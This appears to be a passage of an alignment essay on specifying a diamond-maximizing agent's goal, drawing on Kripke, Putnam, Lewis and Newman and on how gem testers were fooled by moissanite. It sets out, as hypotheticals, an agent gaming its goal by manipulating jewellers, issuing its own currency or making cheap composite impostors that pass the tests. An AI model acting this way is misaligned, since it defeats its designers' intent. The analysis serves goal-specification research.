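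The agent still has very different reasons to act under the two readings. Comparing plans B and C isolates the value of influencing the jewellers, which is 900 tonnes on the role reading and zero on the realizer reading. On the realizer reading, the agent therefore leaves the jewellers alone if paying them costs anything.

That agent would rather find out what jewellers sell before choosing. It would then pick A in the likely case and C in the unlikely one, for an expected 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 190 tonnes, which is 90 more than it expects if it chooses without knowing. The agent on the role reading gains nothing from the information, because plan B gives it 1,000 tonnes whatever jewellers sell today.

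Arbital recommends that an agent with several candidates for its goal object ask its programmers about them rather than maximize a probabilistic mix, especially when the candidates call for different strategies. Here the agent could find out whether to make diamond or silicon carbide by asking one question.

### Names that keep their reference

The realizer reading is close to a view that Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam developed about names for natural kinds, such as gold and water. Both held that the meaning of such a name depends on the things it refers to, not on a description or a list of defining properties. Hacking argues in *Putnam's Theory of Natural Kinds and Their Names Is Not the Same as Kripke's* that their theories ended up very different, although philosophers often speak of a single Kripke–Putnam theory.

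Kripke's central idea is the rigid designator, a term that names the same thing in every possible world. He argued in *Naming and Necessity* that if two rigid designators name the same thing, the statement that they do is necessarily true. Cohen's *Kripke* (2008) lists his examples, including "Water = H₂O" and "Gold has atomic number 79", which people could learn only by experiment.

A description of a thing's role can still help people decide what a rigid term names in our world, but it doesn't determine what the term names in other possible worlds. Pelman's *Metaphysics of Pain; Semantics of 'Pain'* quotes Kripke's example of heat. People identified heat by the sensation it produces in them, and it turned out to be the motion of molecules. On Kripke's view, "heat" then names molecular motion even in a world where molecular motion produces no such sensation in anyone. If another phenomenon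 produced the sensation there, that phenomenon would not be heat.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rigid Designators* explains that a rigid term, as we use it, names the same thing in every possible world, even if the inhabitants of some worlds use it for something else. An agent on the realizer reading therefore gains nothing by persuading everyone to call silicon carbide "diamond".

Putnam made the point with a thought experiment in *Meaning and Reference* (1973), and at greater length in *The Meaning of "Meaning"*. He imagined a planet, Twin Earth, that is almost exactly like ours. Its seas and rivers hold a liquid that looks and tastes like water and quenches thirst, but has a long and complicated chemical formula, abbreviated XYZ. English speakers there call it "water". In 1750, before anyone on either planet knew the chemistry, an Earthman called Oscar and his double on Twin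 Earth could have had exactly the same thoughts and feelings about the liquid they drank. Putnam held that their word "water" nevertheless referred to different things, H₂O for Oscar and XYZ for his double. If Oscar had called a glass of XYZ "water", he would have been mistaken, though chemists could not have shown this until about fifty years later.

Suppose engineers on the two planets write the same program, which maximizes the liquid that fills the local seas and quenches thirst. On the role reading, each agent would accept whichever liquid was easier to put in the seas. On the realizer reading, the same program gives the two agents different goals, and the agent from Earth would place no value on an ocean of XYZ.

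Lewis did not think anyone had to accept Putnam's verdict. In *Reduction of Mind* (1994), he associated the word "water" with a cluster of conditions: it is a colourless liquid, supports life, belongs to a natural kind, is abundant around here and is called "water". XYZ meets some of these conditions but not others, and nobody has decided whether that is enough. We might therefore agree in one conversation that Twin Earth has a different kind of water, and in another that it has none. But a maximizer cannot leave the matter undecided, because it has to assign some utility to an ocean of XYZ.

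### Jade and the problem of sameness

The realizer reading assumes that one material fills the role, but the word "jade" applies to two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. According to Putnam, their very different structures produce the same unusual texture. He thought that if H₂O and XYZ had both been plentiful on Earth, we would have said that there were two kinds of water. He added that if a word covers a great many hidden structures, what it applies to depends on superficial characteristics, not structure.

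To value a material wherever it occurs, an agent also needs a test for whether two samples are the same material. Putnam's test was that they agree in their important physical properties, though he admitted that importance depends on people's interests. The important properties are usually what something is made of and how its parts are arranged, but "water" can mean the pure chemical in one conversation and the contents of Lake Michigan in another. People may even call XYZ "water" when they use it as water.

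*Externalism without Essentialism* argues that the way scientists classify things does not support Kripke's essentialism, the view that each kind has an underlying nature it could not lack. The paper also argues that Putnam cannot defend his verdict about Twin Earth without essentialism. If the paper is right, chemistry alone does not determine what counts as the same material. The programmers have to choose how alike two samples must be, and their choice settles cases such as carbon-13.

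### Different realizers for different populations

In his 1980 essay "Mad Pain and Martian Pain", Lewis argued that a role term could name different things in different populations. Schwitzgebel (2011) summarizes the essay in *David Lewis, Anesthesia by Genocide, and a Materialistic Trilemma*. Injury might put a Martian in a state that makes him wince and pull away, though nothing in his body resembles a human nervous system. A madman's brain might go into the state that is pain in other people, but for unusual reasons and with unusual effects. Lewis wanted to say that both are in pain, so he proposed that a creature is in pain if it is in the state that fills the pain role for the appropriate population. Four considerations help to decide which population is appropriate: whether it is us, since the word is ours, whether the creature belongs to it, whether the creature is unexceptional in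 it, and whether it is a natural kind such as a species.

Schwitzgebel pointed out that Lewis's account has a bizarre consequence, which is that a person's pain could become hunger without any change inside him. A madman might be in a state that fills the pain role for most people but the hunger role for him and perhaps a few others. On Lewis's account he is in pain. If he killed everyone who was not mad like him, he would no longer be exceptional, and the same state would be hunger. Schwitzgebel called this "anesthesia by genocide" and noted that reproduction, or the splitting of a species, could have the same effect.

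Plan B exploits a definition in the same way. The agent leaves the silicon carbide as it is and changes the surroundings that determine whether it counts as diamond. If a role depends on what is normal, common or best in some group, an agent that values the role itself has a reason to change the group.

An anonymous commenter on Schwitzgebel's post replied that the appropriate population could be extinct, so killing everyone would not help the madman. Schwitzgebel answered that whether someone is in pain today would then depend on distant events that might have left no trace in that person. This is hard to believe about pain. It is less strange for a goal to depend on the past, but an agent may have trouble learning about past events that left no trace. If the records of what jewellers sold are lost, an agent on the realizer reading may never be able to improve on its probabilities of 0.9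 and 0.1.

### Goals that are about the role

Some goals are about the role. A factory that buys diamond grit to grind ceramic parts should switch to silicon carbide if that does the job for less. People who save money want whatever shops and banks will accept when they spend it. An agent told to save money in France in 1990 would, on the realizer reading, still be hoarding francs, which French shops stopped accepting in 2002.

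The same substance can serve both sorts of goal. Putnam noted that gold is important partly as a monetary metal and partly because most people want a gold wedding ring to be made of gold, not just look like it. If a government replaces its gold coins with notes, people can spend the notes just as well. But someone who discovers that a jeweller has replaced the gold in their ring with brass has lost something, even if nobody else ever notices. Collectors and couples who buy diamonds also tend to care what the stone is made of, and the definition of a diamond maximizer is meant to capture the same kind of goal.

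Pain relief is a goal about a role. Lewis asked readers to remember a severe pain and imagine that a different bodily state had filled the pain role on that occasion, with everything else as similar as possible. He doubted that they could tell the difference without a laborious investigation. If "pain" named only the state that actually fills the role, they would not have been in pain in the imagined case, and he thought they would easily have noticed that. A doctor who wants to relieve pain presumably wants to relieve it in the imagined case too.

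Kripke disagreed with Lewis about whether "pain" is rigid, but Pelman argues that their views have the same implications for every possible case. Kripke thought that a pain could not exist without being felt as pain, and that anything felt as pain is pain. On those assumptions, a word that always names the same state and a word that names whatever is felt as pain apply to exactly the same states. Pelman's definitions can also be used to test whether valuing a role differs from valuing the material that fills it. A property is necessary for a thing if the thing has it in every world where it exists, and sufficient if nothing else has it in any world. If filling the role is both necessary and sufficient for being the wanted material in every future that the agent can reach, the two readings of the goal pick out the same material in all of those futures. Being the hardest clear stone that jewellers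 sell is neither necessary nor sufficient for being diamond, so the two readings can differ for a goal defined by that role.

Even when a goal is about the role, defining it that way can give an agent an unwanted incentive to change what fills the role. An agent that maximizes tonnes of whatever will grind the factory's parts could persuade the factory to make them out of chalk, so that sand could grind them. An agent that maximizes money could issue its own tokens and get people to accept them. The owner of the savings wanted the agent to keep up with changes in the currency without causing them.

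One compromise is to value whatever would fill the role if the agent did nothing. If $a_0$ stands for doing nothing, the utility function is

$$U_{\text{baseline}}(h,a)=M(R(h,a_0);\,h,a)$$

The savings agent would then have switched from francs to euros when France did, but would have gained nothing by introducing tokens of its own. The drawback is that the agent has to predict a future in which it does nothing. If it makes that prediction again each morning, the starting point already includes the changes it caused yesterday, so its new goal will reflect them.

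### Treating the realizer as a historical fact

Arbital lists two things researchers would need to show about an agent whose program looks for the valued objects in its world model. The agent must have no motive to arrange the universe so that the program identifies its utility in a particular way. It must also treat the identity and boundaries of the valued objects as a historical fact, not as something its future decisions can affect. Arbital presents both as items on a research agenda and does not say how to achieve them.

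In theory, the realizer reading satisfies both conditions. The term $R(h_0)$ does not contain the agent's action, so no action can change which material counts. But the agent must also apply this rule when its model changes. Each time the identification program runs again, it must search the new model for whatever filled the role at the original date. If it instead searches for whatever fills the role now, the agent's goal will change whenever jewellers change their stock, and an agent whose goal is to maximize whatever the program will find once again has a reason to choose plan B.

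The date must be earlier than anything the agent can influence. If the programmers fix the realizer a year after they switch the agent on, it has a year to influence the jewellers, and plan B recovers its 900-tonne advantage over plan C. For a natural kind, it should matter little which earlier date they choose. Putnam maintained that "gold" and its equivalents in other languages have referred to essentially the same metal for two thousand years, although methods of identifying it have improved enormously. Programmers could therefore check their description by applying it at several dates before the agent existed. If it picks out carbon diamond in 1800, 1900 and 2000, they can be more confident in it. If it picks out francs at one date and euros at another, the goal was probably about the role.

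The programmers have to specify a place or a population as well as a date, for example by referring to the stones on sale in their own country before the agent first ran. In Putnam's story, Twin Earth is in our own galaxy, so "the liquid that actually fills the seas" fits two liquids even at a single moment.

The agent must also treat the fact as independent of its choice. The expected utilities above use $P(h)$, the probability of each hypothesis whatever the agent does. An agent that follows evidential decision theory instead uses $P(h\mid a)$, the probability given that it chooses $a$. It might reason that programmers surrounded by silicon carbide jewellery would have been more likely to build an agent that makes silicon carbide. If choosing plan C raised the probability that silicon carbide was the realizer all along from 0.1 to 0.2, the plan's expected utility would double to 200 tonnes.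 The agent would then choose a plan partly because the choice is evidence of a favourable past, even though the choice cannot change that past.

Fixing the goal to the realizer makes any mistake in identifying the realizer permanent. Suppose the programmers define diamond as the same material as ten stones on a tray, but the supplier cheated them by sending glass. An agent that takes this definition literally will make glass for as long as it runs. Discovering the fraud won't correct the goal, because the condition that keeps the agent from changing its goal also ties that goal to the material that was on the tray.

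Putnam gave a better account of what pointing at a sample does. Someone who points to a glass and says "this is water" presupposes that the liquid is the same as most of what other speakers call water. If the glass turns out to contain gin, the speaker does not intend the definition to stand, and fallback conditions apply. Programmers could build a similar condition into the agent's goal. The tray would count as the sample only if its stones were the same material as most of the stones that gem experts had called diamond before the agent existed. Otherwise, the agent would use the experts' stones as the sample. This would protect the goal against one dishonest supplier, but not against a fake that had fooled most of the experts.

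Such a fake might still be detectable. Putnam imagined a piece of metal that passed every test for gold in Archimedes' day but was not gold. It would have behaved differently from the real gold in some further experiment, perhaps by separating into two metals when it melted, and Archimedes would eventually have suspected it. An agent could look for odd stones among its samples in the same way, as long as the genuine ones outnumbered the fakes.

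Mixed samples are harder, because there may be no error to find. If a tray of jade holds six pieces of jadeite and four of nephrite, a rule that follows the majority makes jadeite the goal and gives nephrite no value. If the programmers had happened to swap two pieces of jadeite for nephrite, the goal would have been nephrite. The agent also shouldn't assign a probability of 0.6 to jadeite, as if it were unsure which mineral the programmers meant. They may not have known that there were two, and nothing the agent could learn about the stones would show which one they had in mind. Putnam's treatment of jade suggests counting both. If the tray held ten different minerals with nothing in common except their texture, he would let the texture decide what counts. The agent would then value anything with that texture, so its goal would be about the role rather than the minerals that fill it.

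## How the wrong thing can fill the role

Fixing an agent's goal to whatever filled a role before the agent acted does not ensure that the right thing filled it. Some descriptions of the role are so abstract that almost any collection of objects fits them. Others are concrete, like a jeweller's checklist, but the wrong material can still meet every criterion.

### One pattern, six realizers

In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), Bertrand Russell argued that we know the qualities of our own perceptions but only the structure of the things that cause them. The mathematician Max Newman replied in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928). He first defined "structure" precisely. Two systems have the same structure if their members can be paired off one to one so that related members of one system always match related members of the other. A map with a dot for each person in a group and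 a line between the dots of people who know each other has the same structure as the group, although its dots and lines don't resemble people or acquaintance.

Suppose the world contains only a diamond, a ruby and a piece of glass. The diamond is the next harder thing after the ruby, and the ruby is the next harder thing after the glass. The programmers keep only the pattern. Their theory claims that there is some relation $R$ that holds from $x$ to $y$ and from $y$ to $z$, and between no other pairs, and they define "diamond" as whatever is $x$. In Russell's logic any set of ordered pairs counts as a relation, so six assignments satisfy the theory:

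| $x$ | $y$ | $z$ | Pairs that make up $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| diamond | ruby | glass | (diamond, ruby), (ruby, glass) |
| diamond | glass | ruby | (diamond, glass), (glass, ruby) |
| ruby | diamond | glass | (ruby, diamond), (diamond, glass) |
| ruby | glass | diamond | (ruby, glass), (glass, diamond) |
| glass | diamond | ruby | (glass, diamond), (diamond, ruby) |
| glass | ruby | diamond | (glass, ruby), (ruby, diamond) |

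Each object is $x$ in two of the six rows, so the description fits the glass as well as it fits the diamond. It would also fit any other three objects, so we learn from it only that the world contains at least three things.

The general proof takes one step. Let the required structure be a relation $S$ on $n$ points, and let the world contain $n$ things. Pair the things with the points in any way, writing $f(x)$ for the point that goes with $x$, and define

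$$R(x,y)\ \text{holds exactly when}\ S(f(x),f(y))\ \text{holds}$$

Then $R$ has the required structure. There are $n!$ ways to choose the pairing. If the structure has $s$ symmetries, counting the one that leaves every point in place, the pairings produce $n!/s$ different relations. The chain above has one symmetry, so there are 6 relations. With ten things and one symmetry, there are 3,628,800. Newman concluded that if we know only the structure of the outside world, we know nothing about it except, in theory, how many things it contains.

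Giving the relation a suggestive name does not help. Russell's relation seems to have been "causal continuity", but Newman pointed out that if we know only its structure, the name is just a label for whatever has that structure. Likewise, programmers who rename $R$ "harder than" add nothing to their theory.

### What the old words protect

The five clauses from around 1800 do better because they use "scratches", "burns" and other words that already have a meaning. A Ramsey sentence normally keeps some words of this kind, since it replaces only a theory's new terms with variables. *Ramsey equivalence* (2017), a paper on the philosophy of science, explains that if the variables range over every possible set of things, a Ramsey sentence is true exactly when the original theory has a model that matches the world in everything the old words can express, including the number of things. Anything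 else the theory said about its new terms is lost. The proof again uses Newman's method, which pairs the members of the model with the things in the world so that all the old words agree, then maps each set that a new word names in the model to the corresponding set in the world.

The paper also describes a case in which the wrong thing cannot fill the role. A theory of colour says that no object is both red and blue, that an object is red exactly when scarlet particles make it up, and that it is blue exactly when azure particles do. Once we know which objects are red and which are blue, only one answer is possible about the particles. But the theory then amounts to defining "made of scarlet particles" as "red". Beth's theorem shows that this holds generally in first-order logic, which has variables for things but not for properties. If a first-order theory fixes what a new word applies to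 given all the facts in the old vocabulary, it also implies an explicit definition of that word in the old vocabulary. A first-order description that uniquely identifies diamond could therefore have been an ordinary definition from the start. Some stronger logics lack this property.

Even with the old words in place, whether the definition works depends on what its variables range over. Suppose "material" could mean any collection of samples, and the world contains ten diamonds. Every collection of one or more of them scratches ruby and burns to a gas that clouds lime-water, and there are $2^{10}-1=1{,}023$ such collections. Because more than one collection fits, "diamond" names nothing under Lewis's rule. The first clause, that diamond is a kind of material, has to exclude collections such as "the diamonds in the left-hand drawer", but the programmers have not said what a kind is.

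### Putnam's version for a whole language

In 1976 Hilary Putnam presented an argument that extends the problem to every word we use. It begins with a theory that passes every test we could apply: it is consistent, predicts every observation correctly and is as simple as anyone could wish. Suppose it also implies, correctly, that there are infinitely many things. Such a theory has models of every infinite size, by a standard theorem of logic. We can therefore pick a model the same size as the world, pair its members with the parts of the world, and let each word refer to the things paired with those it picks out in the model. The whole theory is then true. Putnam asked what it could then mean to suggest that an ideal theory might still be false.

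In *Putnam's Paradox* (1997), the philosopher Bas van Fraassen illustrates the argument with a language that has one word of its own, "water". According to its theory, infinitely many things are water and infinitely many are not. If the universe contains finitely many water molecules, it contains finitely many samples of water, and the theory is false. But if the only rule for interpreting "water" is that it must agree with every reported observation, the theory can be made true in an infinite world. People make finitely many reports, which leaves infinitely many things unclassified, and an interpretation can count infinitely many of these as water and infinitely many as not water. A programmer who shows an agent a thousand stones labelled "diamond" or "not diamond" has the same problem, because the labels don't determine whether the next stone counts as a diamond.

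In *Putnam's Paradox*, Lewis (1984) credited Newman with anticipating Putnam's argument and took it to refute global descriptivism, the view that our entire vocabulary is defined at once as referring to whatever makes our total theory true. Almost any world can make almost any theory true in this way, so something else must limit what words refer to. Lewis thought his own method of defining new terms by old ones was safe because the old terms already refer to something.

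Putnam answered any proposed limit on interpretation by saying that stating it is "just more theory". If we say that words must refer to natural kinds, we have only added another sentence, and a strange enough interpretation of "natural kind" will make that sentence true as well. Lewis replied that the interpretation has to obey the limit, not just make a sentence about it true. For example, if programmers add "diamond is a natural kind" to an agent's description, the agent has one more phrase to interpret. They could instead write the search so that it never considers an unnatural candidate, leaving no phrase to reinterpret.

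Van Fraassen thought the puzzle needs no special limit. An interpretation of English that doesn't assign cats to the word "cat" is wrong, and English speakers can say so because they already use the word. If they couldn't describe the things in the world, they couldn't pick out Putnam's strange interpretation either. It would exist only in the sense that coordinate systems exist for a perfectly uniform sphere, where nobody can say which point is the North Pole. He accepted that this reply doesn't help anthropologists who have only recordings of an unknown language. Programmers who examine a learned world model resemble those anthropologists. They have no prior use of its internal symbols, so they do need a limit on the search.

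### Searching only for natural kinds

Lewis's preferred limit, which he took from the philosopher G. H. Merrill, applies to the candidates themselves. Most sets are arbitrary jumbles, and only the minority whose boundaries follow real similarities and differences are eligible for words to refer to. Lewis made eligibility a matter of degree. The class of silver things ranks above the class of metal things, which ranks above the class of green things. The class of "grue" things, which are green if someone examines them before a certain date and blue otherwise, ranks lower, though far above a random jumble. The best interpretation balances making our theories true against choosing eligible referents. Williams (2007) considers this the best response open to philosophers who hold that words mean whatever the best overall interpretation assigns to them.

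Newman had already considered and rejected a similar defence of Russell. The defence was that only real relations count, and that a mere list of pairs is a fictitious one. But someone could put numbered stickers on the three stones, in any order, and let $R$ hold from each stone to the one with the next number. That relation is real, though trivial. To exclude it, Russell would have to say that only important relations count, and Newman saw no way to compare the importance of relations when all we know about them is which things they connect. An agent that searches its own world model knows more than this. Its model predicts that a harder stone will scratch a softer one and that the sticker numbers will have no effect, so the agent can prefer relations that support predictions.

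The agent needs a measure of naturalness for everything its model can express. One obvious measure is the length of the shortest definition in the model's basic terms. The agent could then rank each candidate by

$$\text{score}=\text{number of clauses satisfied}-\lambda\times\text{length of definition}$$

where $\lambda$ is the weight the programmers give to naturalness. Suppose "carbon" has length 1 and "carbon with four bonds per atom" has length 3. Diamond satisfies all five clauses from 1800 and scores $5-3\lambda$. Carbon in general satisfies three, since some of it is neither hard nor clear, and scores $3-\lambda$. Diamond wins if $\lambda$ is less than 1. If $\lambda$ is greater than 1, the agent makes whichever form of carbon is cheapest, probably charcoal. The weight has to be high enough to exclude the contents of the left-hand drawer but low enough to keep diamond separate from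 soot.

A new theory of physics can also change the ranking, since it changes the basic terms in which the agent measures length. Melia and Saatsi (2006), in *Ramseyfication and theoretical content*, considered several ways of restricting the variables, including a restriction to natural properties. *Ramsey equivalence* reports their objection that a property scientists took to be fundamental sometimes turns out to be a disjunction of several. Jade would have been an example if chemists in 1800 had listed it as a basic kind. A description restricted to natural properties could lose its realizer after such a discovery, which is the kind of change it was supposed to survive.

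The restriction can also make the result depend on how the programmers phrase the description. Suppose the agent's catalogue is limited to an official list, and the only property on the list is one that everything has. The agent can then find a realizer for "something has property $X$" but not for "something lacks property $X$". Yet a theory that some stones are clear is equivalent to a theory that some stones are not cloudy, if "cloudy" just means "not clear". The natural remedy is to add everything that can be defined from the listed properties, but Melia and Saatsi pointed out that in any world without a high degree of symmetry, each object has some description that fits nothing else. By joining enough of these descriptions with "or", the agent can define any set of stones, including the ones in the drawer. The programmers therefore also need to limit the length of definitions, which again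 requires them to choose $\lambda$.

Where naturalness works, it solves only part of the problem. Leuenberger (2010), in *Humility and Constraints on O-Language*, separates two threats in Putnam's argument. Triviality means that every consistent theory comes out true, and indeterminacy means that even a true theory doesn't settle what its words refer to. Naturalness deals with triviality but not with indeterminacy, since Lewis's late argument about properties trading places applies even to perfectly natural ones. Leuenberger argues that Lewis's argument depends on an undefended assumption that the old vocabulary captures only the structure of the world. If some old words capture more, we can use them to tell some of the swapped properties apart. So even a search restricted to perfectly natural candidates needs a rich set of old words.

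### Keeping the causal words

Newman himself suggested that we stop treating every relation as unknown. He thought we can say something substantial about unperceived events if we directly understand at least one relation between them, which he called causal proximity. If the theory about the three stones keeps the phrase "is the next harder thing after" with its ordinary meaning, instead of replacing it with $R$, the theory has one realizer instead of six.

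Melia and Saatsi defended a similar policy. They argued that a Ramsey sentence can keep words that apply to both observable and unobservable things, such as "is part of" or "has velocity $v$". Critics had assumed that it must replace every word that applies to unobservable things. *Ramsey equivalence* (2016), an earlier version of the paper on colour theory, accepts Melia and Saatsi's point but notes, much as they did, that Newman's problem remains for whatever words the theorist replaces.

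Every word that an agent's programmers keep is one more that they must locate in the world model. Newman saw a version of this difficulty with causal proximity, which people learn about from their own perceptions and must then extend to the inside of an atom. He admitted that once Russell relied on such a relation, Russell could no longer claim that the meaning of every term in his theory was beyond doubt.

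A fixed relation also can't guarantee a unique realizer when new things turn up. If we add silicon carbide, which is harder than ruby but softer than diamond, to the three stones, the order from hardest to softest becomes diamond, silicon carbide, ruby, glass. The description "the next harder thing after something that is itself the next harder thing after something else" now fits both diamond and silicon carbide, even though every word in it is clear.

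### Requiring the description to hold in other circumstances

Scientific theories say more than which properties go together. They say that some properties depend on others, or that two properties go together as a matter of law. Melia and Saatsi therefore proposed adding modal operators, which are phrases such as "it is physically necessary that", to the Ramsey sentence. If $\Box$ stands for that phrase, the theory becomes

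$$\exists R\ \Box\,T(R)$$

This says that there is some $R$ of which $T$ is true in every physically possible situation, not just the actual one. The operator looks useful for an agent. For example, all the stones in the left-hand drawer may happen to scratch ruby, but if someone put a marble in the drawer, "the stones in the drawer" would no longer fit. To apply this test, the agent needs a model that represents laws, and it has to work out what each candidate would do in many situations that never occur. It already does similar work when it compares plans.

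*Ramsey equivalence* proves, however, that Newman's problem returns if the variable can range over any rule that picks out a relation in each situation. The theory then needs only a suitable relation in each situation separately, because a rule can splice these together. If two possible situations each have the same three stones and six suitable relations, a rule can combine any relation from the first with any from the second, giving 36 realizers instead of six. With $m$ situations there are $6^m$. A spliced candidate for diamond might be "the stones in the drawer if nobody has put a marble there, and the clear stones on the table otherwise".

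To exclude splices, the agent must search only for candidates that one reasonably simple definition picks out in every situation. The paper shows that combining modal operators with a restriction to definable candidates avoids the collapse. If the programmers allow a suitable range of definitions, two theories then count as equivalent exactly when each can be translated into the other. So the modal operator has to be combined with something like naturalness. It also provides a check on how candidates behave in circumstances that nobody has observed, which a list of natural kinds does not.

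### Stones that pass for diamond

None of these restrictions would exclude moissanite, jewellers' name for silicon carbide. It is as natural a kind as diamond, it has a stable set of causes and effects, and it would behave the same way in another drawer. Cei and French note that "There is a bald male in the room with Juha" is true whether the bald male is Angelo or Joe. Both men are ordinary, but the sentence contains too little information to distinguish them.

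The table compares diamond with two materials that people sell in its place and with lonsdaleite, a rare form of carbon whose layers stack differently. The values are rounded or given as ranges because they vary with the sample. Mohs hardness ranks materials by which ones can scratch others, and ruby has a hardness of 9. The refractive index measures how strongly a material bends light.

| Property | Diamond | Cubic zirconia | Moissanite | Lonsdaleite |
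|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made of | carbon | mainly zirconium oxide | silicon carbide | carbon |
| Mohs hardness | 10 | 8.25–8.5 | 9.25 | 7–8 in impure natural samples; a pure crystal may be harder than diamond |
| Refractive index | 2.42 | 2.15–2.18 | 2.65–2.69 | about 2.40 |
| Density (g/cm³) | 3.52 | 5.6–6.0 | 3.22 | about 3.5 if pure |
| Thermal conductivity (W/m·K) | about 1,000–2,200 | 2–3 | about 230–490 | probably high, but large pure crystals are not available to measure |

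Any one property is easy to match. Topaz has almost the same density as diamond. Strontium titanate, which jewellers sold as imitation diamond in the 1950s, has a refractive index of 2.41, close to diamond's, but a steel knife can scratch it. A combination of properties excludes many more materials. Suppose a jeweller starts with ten clear materials: glass, quartz, topaz, colourless sapphire, zircon, strontium titanate, cubic zirconia, moissanite, a large pure crystal of lonsdaleite, and diamond.

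| Test, in order | Materials it removes | Number left |
|---|---|---|
| Refractive index above 2 | glass, quartz, topaz, sapphire, zircon | 5 |
| Scratches ruby | strontium titanate, cubic zirconia | 3 |
| Conducts heat very well | none | 3 |
| Density between 3.4 and 3.6 | moissanite | 2 |
| Does not split light into two rays | lonsdaleite | 1 |

The heat test removes nothing here, but it would have removed seven materials if the jeweller had used it first. Hardness and good conduction of heat often go together, since both tend to come from light atoms with strong bonds. The number of tests on a list is therefore a poor guide to how much it excludes. The last test separates diamond from lonsdaleite, which the programmers may not want. Whether lonsdaleite should count depends on what they value, so further measurements won't answer that question.

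### The probe that accepted moissanite

Cubic zirconia reached the jewellery trade in the late 1970s and looked enough like diamond to fool customers. Jewellers began to use thermal probes to tell the two apart. A probe measures how quickly its heated metal tip cools when it touches a stone. Diamond conducts heat several hundred times better than cubic zirconia, so even a cheap instrument could separate them. Its makers could set the line between "diamond" and "not diamond" almost anywhere in that gap.

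In the late 1990s the American company C3, now Charles & Colvard, began to sell clear moissanite as a gem. Moissanite conducts heat less well than diamond but about a hundred times better than cubic zirconia, so it passed the probes' threshold for diamond. The probes worked exactly as before and gave the reading for diamond when they tested moissanite. In principle a better instrument could separate the two by heat conduction alone, but the stone's size, temperature and metal setting all affect the reading.

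Jewellers added other tests. Moissanite splits light in two, so its rear facet edges look double through a magnifying glass, whereas a diamond's look single. The jeweller has to tilt the stone to see this, because cutters usually orient moissanite so that the doubling isn't visible from directly above. A loose moissanite floats in methylene iodide, a liquid with a density of about 3.3, while a diamond sinks. C3 sold an instrument that detected moissanite by its absorption of near-ultraviolet light, which most colourless diamonds let through. Many later testers combine a thermal probe with a test for electrical conduction, since moissanite usually conducts a little and most diamonds do not.

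The electrical test can reject real diamonds and accept moissanite. Natural blue diamonds conduct because they contain boron, which also gives them their colour. Some recent moissanite is so pure that it conducts too little for certain testers to detect.

### Sorting stones and making them

Before anyone sold clear moissanite, the thermal probe was an almost perfect test for diamond. Its success depended as much on which stones people brought to jewellers as on the physics of diamond. Suppose a jeweller tests 10,000 clear stones, of which 9,500 are diamond, 495 are cubic zirconia and 5 are moissanite. The probe passes the diamonds and the moissanites, so 5 of the 9,505 stones it passes, or about one in 1,900, are not diamond.

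Now suppose an agent has to produce as many tonnes as it can of whatever passes the probe. With a fixed budget, it makes the material $m$ that solves

$$\min_m\ \text{cost}(m)\quad\text{such that } m \text{ passes every test on the list}$$

If moissanite is the cheapest material that passes, the agent makes nothing else, and the error rate goes from one in 1,900 to 100 per cent, however common moissanite was among the jeweller's stones. A list for an agent that manufactures has to exclude every material the agent could make more cheaply than diamond, whereas a list for sorting only has to exclude the impostors that people are likely to meet.

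The five tests that left only diamond among ten materials would also admit a clear crystal of cubic boron nitride, which contains no carbon. This synthetic material, which manufacturers use for grinding steel, scratches ruby, conducts heat very well and does not split light. Its refractive index is about 2.1 and its density is about 3.5. Jewellers have no reason to worry about it, since manufacturers produce it mostly as small grains and nobody sells it as a gem. But an agent that can design its own furnaces is not limited to what manufacturers produce.

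A simple model shows how the size of the search matters. Let $N$ be the number of materials other than diamond that the agent considers. If each has a probability $p$ of passing any one test, and the tests are independent, the expected number of impostors that pass all $k$ tests is

$$N\,p^k$$

Suppose a jeweller has 10 candidates and 3 independent tests, and a wrong candidate passes each test with probability $p=0.1$. The expected number of wrong candidates that pass all 3 tests is 0.01, so the jeweller is unlikely to be fooled. With a billion candidates, about a million would pass the same 3 tests, and it would take 12 tests to bring the expected number down to 0.001. Real tests overlap, as heat and hardness tests do, so the agent's programmers would need more than 12.

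The agent also saves money on any property the list leaves out. People who sort natural stones don't need to check whether a diamond will last, since it has usually survived for a billion years before it reaches them. But if permanence is not on the list, the agent has no reason to pay for it, and a stone that passes the tests today and crumbles next year is as good as any other. The agent can also exploit properties that are on the list if the tests apply separately to different parts of the object. For example, it could glue a moissanite top to a cubic zirconia base with a density of 5.8, with the base making up about 12 per cent of the volume. The whole stone would then have the density of diamond, and its top would still scratch ruby and pass the thermal probe.

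Rewarding a stone for how much of each property it has can be worse than using sharp cut-offs. Moissanite bends light more than diamond does and spreads it into colours more than twice as strongly, so an agent that maximizes sparkle prefers moissanite even if the two are equally easy to get. The description has to specify diamond's actual refractive index rather than reward higher values.

### How long the list has to be

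The programmers could keep adding properties until only diamond fits the description. Narrowing the refractive index to between 2.41 and 2.43 excludes moissanite, cubic zirconia and cubic boron nitride. X-ray scattering is even more selective, because the pattern depends on how a crystal's atoms are arranged and how far apart they are. Very few materials could match diamond's scattering pattern, density and combustion products all at once, and any that did would have to be almost the same as diamond. The description can still avoid the words "carbon" and "atom", because it mentions only what happens when X-rays hit the stone or when it burns.

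An agent that makes diamonds can use a much stricter list of tests than a jeweller who sorts them. If each of 12 tests wrongly rejects 1 per cent of genuine diamonds, and the errors are independent, a jeweller who uses all 12 throws away about 11 per cent of the genuine diamonds. The agent loses almost nothing, because it can choose to make the kind of diamond that passes. Some possible material must be able to pass every test, though, so the programmers have to copy the figures into the list correctly.

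The reply works if the tests apply to every part of the object for as long as the object is supposed to count, and if the listed properties together depend on everything the programmers care about. It also assumes that the list describes how the stone really behaves, not an instrument's readings. Even then, the programmers have to know which differences matter. A list that only diamond satisfies may still let the agent choose between carbon-12 and carbon-13, or between one large crystal and a heap of dust.

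The list of tests does not have to exclude every material other than diamond. If diamond is the cheapest material that passes, the agent makes diamond, even if a hundred more expensive materials also pass. Each added test can only shrink the set of materials that pass, so the cost of the cheapest one stays the same or rises, until none costs less than diamond. Cubic boron nitride, for instance, generally costs more than diamond grit, so at present the agent would have no reason to substitute it. But costs change. Laboratories now grow gem diamonds for a small fraction of what they cost in the 1990s, which makes substitution less attractive. An agent that does its own research could also find a cheaper way to make something else, years after its programmers last checked the list.

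## Searching an agent's world model for what the description fits

A program can score how well each category in an agent's world model fits a description of diamond, then pass the best match to the utility function. It runs again whenever the agent revises its model. The programmers do not need to know in advance which category will represent diamond, but they must know what a category looks like in the model and write a pattern that the right one will match.

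### Hypotheses that a program can read

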